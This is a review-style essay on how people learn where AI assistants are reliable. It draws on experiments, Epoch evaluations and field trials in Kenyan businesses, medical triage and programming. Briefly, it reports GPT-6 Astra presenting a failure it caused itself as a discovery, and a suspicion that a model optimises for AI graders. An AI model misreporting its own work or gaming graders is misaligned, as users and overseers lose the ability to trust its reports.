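Students who received feedback learned whether to trust the assistant overall. They could not learn which subjects to trust it on from the first four conversations, because within each group its accuracy in those conversations did not depend on the subject. In the third experiment, this kind of learning made some students worse off. Among students who saw confirmation that the assistant was right four times, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% of students whose assistant had the same record but who never saw the correct answers.

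Because an AI's abilities are uneven, a user might see four right answers followed by a wrong one when she moves from tasks it does well to tasks it does badly. A good record makes her more likely to delegate both kinds of task to it.

People may also give more weight to an AI's record than to a person's. In the fourth experiment, participants followed GPT-5 on the last question 90% of the time if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the human advisers often explained correct answers badly, so participants may not have given them credit for being right.

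These experiments were a harsh test of whether users can learn an AI's limits, because the assistant argued for wrong answers by design, students earned nothing for being accurate, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. Unintended errors might be easier to spot, and users might learn more from months of use than from five short conversations.

### When feedback is missing, late or ambiguous

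Months of use would teach users an AI's limits only if they found out which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know. Advice about money, diet or a career may take years to prove right or wrong. A job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the letter an AI helped write, and many questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

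Other tasks do provide quick feedback. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* gives the examples of computer code that either runs or fails, forms with built-in checks, and answers with sources that a user can look up. Users seem most likely to learn an AI's limits from practice on tasks like these, though code can run and still give a wrong result.

Partial feedback can be worse than it sounds, because an unnoticed error looks like a success. Suppose a user notices a share v of the AI's wrong answers and takes everything else to be right. An AI with accuracy a will then seem to be right

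1 − v·(1 − a)

of the time. In the earlier example, the AI was right on 95% of kind A and 40% of kind B, and the user was right on 70% of both. If she notices a quarter of its errors, kind A will seem 99% reliable and kind B 85%. She will conclude that the AI is better than she is at both, and more practice will only make her surer of it. To see that she should keep kind B for herself, she would have to notice more than half of the errors.

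People seem to overlook many errors in work they do with AI. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues that used logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the first, 246 people solved 20 problems and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had got about 17 right, so they made about seven errors and allowed for only three. If a user noticed three in seven of the AI's errors on kind B, the AI would still look 74% reliable to her, which is higher than her own 70%.

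Their confidence was also high whether an answer was right or wrong, so they had little idea which answers to recheck. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. In the second experiment, with 452 participants, the researchers offered a bonus for a correct estimate, but the AI users still overestimated their scores. Dolan notes that most participants pasted in the questions and accepted the answers with little checking.

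These experiments measured self-assessment on a single occasion, so they can't show whether overconfidence fades with experience. Not everyone who uses AI overrates their own performance, either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, every group underestimated its score on a final test of six questions. The group without AI guessed about 0.9 points too low and one group with AI about 0.5, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

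Correcting people's view of their own ability can also cause a new problem, because people who come to think they are better than an AI will tend to reject its good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial on 249 people who solved logic questions with an AI's advice. The paper explains some of the results by suggesting that the tutorial helped people recognise how well they were really doing but may also have led them to think they were better than the AI.

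### Teaching people where an AI fails

If everyday use provides too little feedback, someone else could collect it and teach users the lessons before they start, which researchers call onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assume that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar cases. Their method picks the examples that should improve those decisions most. The learner answers each example, finds out whether she and the AI were right, sees what similar cases have in common, and writes her own rule about when to trust the AI.

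In one study, online workers answered questions about written passages and saw examples chosen to reveal where the AI went wrong. About half correctly identified where it went wrong, and their answers improved. The other half missed it despite the examples. The successful workers may also have been better at the task to begin with.

In a later version, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people the rules instead of asking them to work the rules out. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, they used records of people working with and without an AI to find groups of similar cases in which users relied on it too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, then refined the description using examples from inside and outside the group. One description changed from motorways at night in any weather to motorways at night with little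 traffic.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on a range of subjects with help from GPT-3.5.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
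| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 points based on the groups' standard errors. The people without lessons had seen a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights and 90% when there were more than five. They still did no better than people working alone or the AI alone, so the figures alone did not seem to be enough.

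It is less clear that the written rules made the difference. Another group practised on examples with feedback but no rules, and the researchers chose its examples with an older method. That group reached 80.4%, close enough to both other groups that chance could explain the gaps.

The lessons had no measurable effect on the multiple-choice questions, the task closer to what people ask a chat assistant. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants had less to gain because GPT-3.5 was so much better than they were, and because its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty. The variety of the questions may also have contributed. Looking for traffic lights is the same task every time, so a few rules about the photographs can cover much of what matters.

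Onboarding also needs someone who knows where the AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers use what they learn in testing to describe to users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. This is practical for a system that does one task, but the developer of a general assistant would have to find and describe weak spots across everything its users might ask.

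### From labelled categories to an unlabelled frontier

In the three-task experiment, participants always knew whether they were looking at a grammar, travel or image question. They had to learn only one number for each type, and the numbers were far apart. A user of a general assistant has to work out the categories herself, and much of the variation in reliability may occur within the obvious ones.

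Suppose an AI is right on 60% of travel questions, and a user working alone is right on 50%. After enough practice with feedback, she knows both figures exactly, so she delegates every travel question and gets 60% right. Now suppose the AI's 60% is an average over two equally common types of question. It is right on 95% of ordinary trips and 25% of trips with an unstated requirement, such as a visa for a change of planes. If she could tell the two types apart, she would delegate only the ordinary trips, get 50% of the others right herself, and be right on 72.5% overall. Learning the AI's accuracy on the broad category therefore gives her 10 of the 22.5 percentage points she could gain. To gain the rest, she has to recognise the unstated requirement, which is what a novice is least able to do.

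No experiment described here has shown people learning such boundaries from ordinary use. In the closest evidence, half of the workers missed an AI's weak area even after lessons designed to reveal it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people, so it is hard to say how quickly learning gets worse as the boundary becomes more complicated.

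A user who repeats the same few tasks doesn't need to know all of an AI's limits. An office manager who has an AI summarise the same sales spreadsheet every month, and who checks the totals, gets consistent cases and prompt feedback. After a year, she may know quite well what it tends to get wrong. Practice helps much less when someone asks a question only once, such as where to get a document certified.

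## The view that better models will remove the problem

The fourth view is that developers will make AI errors so rare that users can stop asking where they occur. An office manager, for example, would not need a year to learn an AI assistant's weak spots if it had hardly any.

Knowing where an AI fails pays off only outside the reliability frontier, where a user does better without it. Let u(x) be her chance of getting task x right without the AI. Compared with relying on the AI for everything, perfect knowledge of the frontier gains her the sum of

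p(x)·(u(x) − a(x))

over the tasks where u(x) is larger than a(x). In the earlier example, this gain fell from 15 points to 6 when kind B shrank from half of the user's questions to a fifth. At 2%, it would be only 0.6 points. Better models can shrink the sum by making such tasks rarer or by narrowing the AI's disadvantage on them, much as denser knowledge shortens the spans of Gans's bridge.

Rare errors also make checking less worthwhile, though how rare they must be before checking can stop depends on the stakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong and a check takes two minutes. Someone who checks every answer spends about 33 hours for each error she finds, which makes sense only if the error would be worse than losing those hours. That might be true of a wrong drug dose but not of a mistake in a recipe.

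Some results already come close to what the optimists predict. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a set of 280 jobs to do by itself, and counted a job only if the model completed all of it. Fable 5.1 completed 276. It completed all 160 jobs in one category, so its four failures were among the other 120. It also invented answers to 0.7% of the questions whose answers were not in its documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5.

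### The strongest models in late 2026

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a few ambitious projects that Mollick gave the next version before its public launch in November. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console. It studied the keyboard's software to learn how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and it wrote six playable games at the first attempt. He also asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would use agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about public works projects before bidding opened. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students, but he did not go on to test whether the model could run the business.

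The model still had problems with his third request, a website that would recreate a notoriously hard literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941 and make it enjoyable. Neither Mollick nor the other AI models he used as checkers found a major factual error. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, the model wrote confident readings that ignored Auden's own comments. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

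Mollick concludes that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors and invented facts, and are therefore harder to describe. He bases this on a handful of projects that he chose and judged himself, which are weak evidence of how often the model fails. They also don't show that simple errors have disappeared. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, solved only 3.5% of the visual puzzles that people found easy.

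Epoch AI tested the models more systematically, on its own work. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models were each given a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

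Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the required points. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned the easier points. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

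In November, Hong reported an average of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, Anthropic's best model had gained 17 points within weeks while OpenAI's had gained none. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of general capability. But the two new models were roughly level on that index, so a user who chose by it would not have seen the difference in Hong's results.

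The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. In the October round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

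Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect models to become good enough at other tasks one by one. Optimists think the problem will end this way, but for some time users will still have to know which tasks a model can do well enough.

Other tests from November also found large differences between fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised professional results that match industry standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model could solve extremely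 hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone.

### Fewer errors, but harder to notice

Another failure from Epoch's October round was much harder to notice than a crowded chart. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A reader would have had to check the experiment's settings to find the mistake.

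If the errors that remain are mostly of this kind, users could miss more errors with a better model than with a worse one. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions and a user notices three quarters of its errors. She then accepts wrong answers to 5% of questions. If the next model is wrong on only 8% but she notices just a quarter of its errors, she accepts wrong answers to 6%.

The best-known evidence for this worry is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models from three families, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They ranked the items in each task by how hard people would expect them to be. For addition, they counted how often a digit has to be carried.

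The larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, and they did better on questions that people find easy. But Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could count on the models to make no errors. The newer models usually gave a plausible answer to questions they couldn't answer correctly, where the older ones had often dodged them, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the newer models' failures.

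The researchers also showed people questions with a model's answers and asked them to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say that they were unsure. Participants often marked wrong answers as correct. In all but a very few ranges of difficulty, they made this mistake too often for human checking to be a dependable safeguard.

Developers have replaced all of those models, and Fable 5.1's low rate of invented answers shows that scale does not inevitably make models answer regardless of whether they can do so correctly. Later models still lacked a completely safe zone, as GPT-5.2's mistake on 127 × 82 shows. But a layperson is less likely to run into that error than into the mistakes of 2023, since she would normally use a calculator or a version of the model that has one.

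Optimists can also point out that the number of undetected errors can't exceed the number of errors. In the example above, once a model is wrong on less than 5% of questions, its users accept fewer wrong answers than they did with the old model, even if they notice none of its errors. This argument is strong for questions with a definite answer but weaker for work like the Auden website, where the faults were matters of taste and nobody can count them against an answer key.

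People who hold this view might add that AI can do the checking. Fable 5.2 had other AI agents check the text of the Auden website against the sources, which may be why Mollick found no major factual errors, but the agents did not point out that the result was dull. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, and Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of aiming for whatever an AI grader will rate highly. A second model is therefore a more convincing check on facts than on judgement. It is an open question whether people would catch more of the errors made by today's models than Zhou's participants caught.

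### Updates that make a user's knowledge obsolete

An update that makes an AI more accurate overall can also leave people who have learned its limits with more wrong answers. Suppose an AI is always right on type A questions, which make up 80% of what a user asks, and always wrong on the rest, type B. She has learned this, so she answers type B questions herself and gets 90% of them right. An update then makes the AI right on all type B questions but on only 87.5% of type A. The AI's own accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but if she keeps answering type B questions herself, their joint accuracy falls from 98% to 88%.

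She could do slightly better, reaching 90%, by dropping the rule and using the AI for everything. To get back to 98%, she would have to learn which questions of kind A it now gets wrong. The old AI was worse on average but easier to work with, because its errors were all on one kind of question.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion to their work on error boundaries. They measure an update's compatibility by taking the cases the old model got right and calculating the share the new one also gets right. In the example, that share is 87.5%.

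In one experiment, online workers decided whether objects were faulty, with advice from an AI whose errors followed a pattern they could learn. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The change did no harm when the new AI made mistakes only in cases that workers already distrusted. But when it made mistakes in cases they had learned to trust, the workers and the AI together got worse results than before, even though the AI itself was more accurate.

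Bansal and colleagues found that retraining models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk on more data could introduce many errors the old model had not made. When they penalized these new errors during training, they could avoid many of them with little loss of accuracy. So developers can make improvements less disruptive. This is easier for a system with one job than for a general assistant, whose developer would have to decide which of millions of uses to protect.

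The optimists' main reply is that the damage is temporary. A user who gets feedback will learn the new pattern, and if each update corrects old errors without adding many new ones, her outdated caution will do less and less harm. However, not all the releases of autumn 2026 fit that description. According to Mowshowitz, most of the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, even though it was more capable than its predecessors. A user who switches between companies faces the same risk. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee at Epoch rated GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 on overall capability, 166 to 164, but below it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

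### People who judge AI by an older or free version

Many people's beliefs about AI are out of date because they have never used the strongest models. In October 2026 Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic in May, posted a rough estimate of how much of AI's ability different people have seen. InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives his figures and links to the original post.

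| Experience with language models | Karpathy's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardly any | 6 billion people |
| Occasional use of free chatbots | 1–2 billion |
| Professional use of the strongest public models, mainly for technical work | 20 million |
| Access to the strongest unreleased systems | 5,000 |

These are guesses by someone who now works for a developer, but spending data also suggest that few people pay for the better versions. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post, cites an analysis of electronic receipts by the investment firm a16z. In the sample, 4.5% of US consumers paid for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1% a year earlier.

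Even one product can contain models of very different ages. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its users might suppose. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Someone who tests ChatGPT by talking to it may conclude that AI can't do things that the strongest models do easily. Someone else may read about the mathematics that OpenAI's unreleased models have produced and trust the voice mode with a tax question. The first person will tend to rely on AI too little and the second too much, because each has applied a correct understanding of one model to a different one.

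Better models will not fix the problem by themselves, because it gets worse as the gap between the best and the free versions grows. It would help if the cheaper versions caught up quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best model that anyone can download is about as capable as the leading companies' models from six or seven months earlier. If free assistants lagged by the same amount, most people's impressions would be only slightly out of date, though a company may leave an old model in place for much longer, as happened with the voice mode.

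Karpathy also gives a reason the gap may matter less than it seems. People who ask an AI for a couple of paragraphs hardly notice when it becomes much more capable, because their request never needed much ability. An outdated view of the AI does them little harm until they try something harder, such as a job that would take a person several hours.

### Success half the time on long tasks

Researchers often measure progress on long tasks by a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 16 hours for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. That is a 240-fold increase, but a model that fails half the time on tasks of a given length is not dependable for them.

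The same paper therefore compares the 50% horizon with the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Suppose a job consists of n steps and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right. It then completes the job with probability pⁿ. With 14 steps, that is 49% if p is 95%, and 87% if p is 99%. When the risk of failure stays constant like this throughout a job, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is

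ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5) = 0.32.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had a ratio of about 0.3, which fits a constant risk. The ratio has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Mythos, and it is 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that the risk falls as the work goes on, as it would if whoever is doing the work notices and corrects mistakes. The paper attributes the models' improvement to the extra training that developers introduced with GPT-4, and the remaining gap partly to people monitoring their own work better.

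A lower ratio is not better at every task length. The table compares three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its last two columns assume that the chance of success follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how the risk of failure changes over time.

| Ratio | 80% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant risk) | 5.2 hours | 96% | 6% |
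| 0.2 (models since GPT-4) | 3.2 hours | 91% | 16% |
| 0.04 (people) | 38 minutes | 77% | 32% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower ratio goes with fewer failures on the longest tasks but more on short ones. A low ratio may not reflect self-correction. If some tasks suit a worker and others don't, the unsuitable ones cause failures at every length, which lowers the ratio even if the worker never corrects a mistake. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether a model recovers from its errors or has uneven abilities.

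A 16-hour horizon shrinks to about three hours if the user needs the job done properly 80% of the time. At 99%, the same curve gives only two or three minutes. That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the two points that define the curve, so it only indicates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

But because the ratio has hardly changed since GPT-4, the 80% horizon has also grown about 240-fold, from under a minute to more than three hours. On the same curve, the chance of completing a one-hour task rose from about 1% to 91%, and another fourfold increase in the horizon would raise it to 96%. AI should eventually meet any standard a user sets for a task of fixed length. The evidence supports the optimists on this point, provided that people keep giving AI the same tasks.

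Better models probably won't remove the problem. Someone who finds that an AI can do an hour's work will try it on a day's work. If she always gives it jobs as long as its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, half of them will fail however good it gets. Better models would then let her attempt longer jobs, but she would need to be on her guard just as often.

A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. A user can retry failed tasks in the first case, but in the second she needs to know which tasks the model can complete. Coding tests by Kryukov and Petrov (2026) suggest a pattern closer to the second. Fable 5.1 attempted 21 tasks three times each, succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, and solved all but one task at least once. The unsolved task accounts for three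 of the five failures. The other two must belong to one or two more tasks, which leaves 18 or 19 that the model solved every time. Three runs are too few to prove that the model will always succeed or always fail at a task, but retrying would have helped with at most two tasks. For the unsolved task, it would have been more useful to know in advance that the model was likely to fail.

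## Whether users lose in other settings

The consulting experiment used a task chosen because GPT-4 got it wrong. In other studies, people used AI on their own work or on problems it could solve. Some of them also did worse than they would have without it, though not always because they had misjudged what it could do.

### Three causes of a loss

When people do worse with an AI, the cause may be one or more of the following:

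- Ability: the AI can't do the task, even when it has all the information it needs.
- Communication: the AI could do the task, but the user leaves out something important or misunderstands the answer.
- Choice: the AI could help with some of what the user wants, but she uses it for the wrong tasks or follows the wrong suggestions.

Someone who relies on an AI beyond its ability, or who chooses badly among its uses or suggestions, has failed to tell where it is reliable. A user who describes her symptoms badly, however, may know very well what the AI can do. A list of its weak spots wouldn't help her much, but an AI that asked better questions might.

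Researchers can separate these causes by giving the AI the whole task directly, reading its conversations with users, and comparing its advice with what users did, but few trials do all three.

### Small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) followed 640 Kenyan small business owners between May and November 2023. Their businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and sent the rest links to business training guides, which owners rarely use. Over the next two months, they asked all the owners four times about revenue and profits.

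On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses started out above and below the median. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the margin of error for the gain includes zero.

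About a fifth of the owners' questions were about ideas for new businesses, and many others were about farming, money or finding customers. A man who sold coffee on foot asked how to refuse credit politely. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the owners of weaker businesses lost because they asked for help with harder problems, which would mean the AI was less able to help them. They later dropped that explanation. The weaker and stronger halves had asked similar questions and received similar advice. When the researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which half the business was in, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the AI's answers.

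The stronger and weaker owners followed different advice. The AI gave each owner about two dozen suggestions on average, and the stronger owners tended to pick ones that suited their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. The weaker owners turned more often to discounts and advertising. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 41% of the weaker owners without AI mentioned one or the other when describing recent changes, and that access to the AI raised that share by 12 percentage points.

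This makes choice the most likely cause, but discounts and advertising can't explain the whole loss. If they did, each of those extra 12 owners in every 100 would have had to lose at least two thirds of their revenue or profit. Stronger owners without AI also mentioned discounts or advertising 55% of the time, slightly more than weaker owners with it, so these steps do not harm every business. The weaker owners may have used them at the wrong moment, or followed other bad suggestions that the analysis missed. They may also have lacked the money or skills to carry out better suggestions.

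An owner would have found the harm hard to notice. Average monthly profits rose by more than a quarter in both groups during the study, so she could earn more than before and still earn less than she would have without the adviser. The researchers could detect the loss only because they had a comparison group.

Before the owners started, the researchers warned them that the AI might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and told them to think carefully about what to act on. As with the consultants, this general warning did not prevent the loss. Earlier practice didn't clearly help either. More than a third of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the AI's effect on them was not clearly different from its effect on the others.

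### Medical problems that the models could solve

In Kenya, nobody could say which suggestions were right for each business. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an Oxford-led trial that used problems with agreed answers. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to assess scenarios as if they were at home, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they thought relevant.

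Between August and October 2024, three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
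| Model in conversation with a user: named one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' final answers included a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's were. The chatbots therefore made people worse at working out what might be wrong. They made no clear difference to how well people judged what level of care to seek. Participants judged this correctly only about 43% of the time overall, while the models alone averaged 56%.

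As the table shows, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own and 69% of the time in conversation. This drop of about 26 percentage points occurred before users had a correct suggestion to consider. Much of it was due to poor communication. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

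A single detail could change GPT-4o's advice. Two people assessing a case of bleeding around the brain told it about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Doctors ask questions partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

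Users lost at least another 34 points after the model had named a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues describe this as another breakdown in communication, but it also looks like the problem of choice in Kenya. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

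The AI's ability also played a part. Even with the full scenario, the models often chose the wrong level of care, so a patient who described everything perfectly could still have received bad advice. A more recent test suggests that this weakness persists. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, treated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were and 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home as too urgent.

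Participants tended to be more confident in correct choices of care than in incorrect ones, but they did not seem to notice that the chatbot had made them worse at identifying conditions. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. Users of the other two models were about as willing as the control group.

If poor communication causes much of the loss, better design could reduce it without teaching users where an AI fails. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested this idea in a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Some participants used a basic chatbot, and others used an agent that guided them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more thorough, better suited to the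 patient, and similarly safe. People who used the agent were also more likely to feel better prepared. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether participants would have done better without it, and people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experts can also misjudge whether an AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 real tasks from February to June 2025. For each task, the researchers, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, decided at random whether to allow AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

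| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. With so few people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

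The programmers could skip the AI whenever they expected it not to help. If they had used it only where it saved time, allowing it could hardly have slowed them down. But screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Their decisions about when to use it were therefore one cause of the slowdown, and Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI among the likely reasons.

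The tools also had limits. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. This was partly because the AI struggled with projects averaging more than a million lines of code, and partly because the programmers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down for it to read. The programmers slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. The same tasks might have been inside the frontier for a programmer new to the project.

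The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the difference the AI made. A programmer does each task only once, with AI or without it, so she never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. She can see that her code runs and that her colleagues approve it, but she can't learn from either whether she would have finished sooner without AI. This may be why Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

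Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have been willing to give up some speed. That would make their use of it more reasonable, but it wouldn't explain why they thought they were faster.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. This is compatible with METR's result because the Google engineers all worked on a task the researchers had set, while METR's programmers worked on their own projects, where their experience gave them an advantage over the AI.

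### Later evidence on programmers

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that allowing AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of a small slowdown.

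METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but AI could finish in two. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, so METR couldn't test whether they were right.

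People's own accounts suggest much larger gains. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought it had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey asked about value and covered different people, so both results could be correct. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

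Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect of coding agents from output instead of opinion. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this he calculated that the agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, assuming that the code was as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with him, and his estimate has no comparison group. Still, a gain that large would be hard to reconcile with a continuing slowdown, at least at Anthropic. Programmers who lost time with early-2025 tools probably no longer do, but they may still be unable to say how much they gain.

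### How common the loss is

In most trials, people do better with AI on average. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well at working on new products as teams without it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain.

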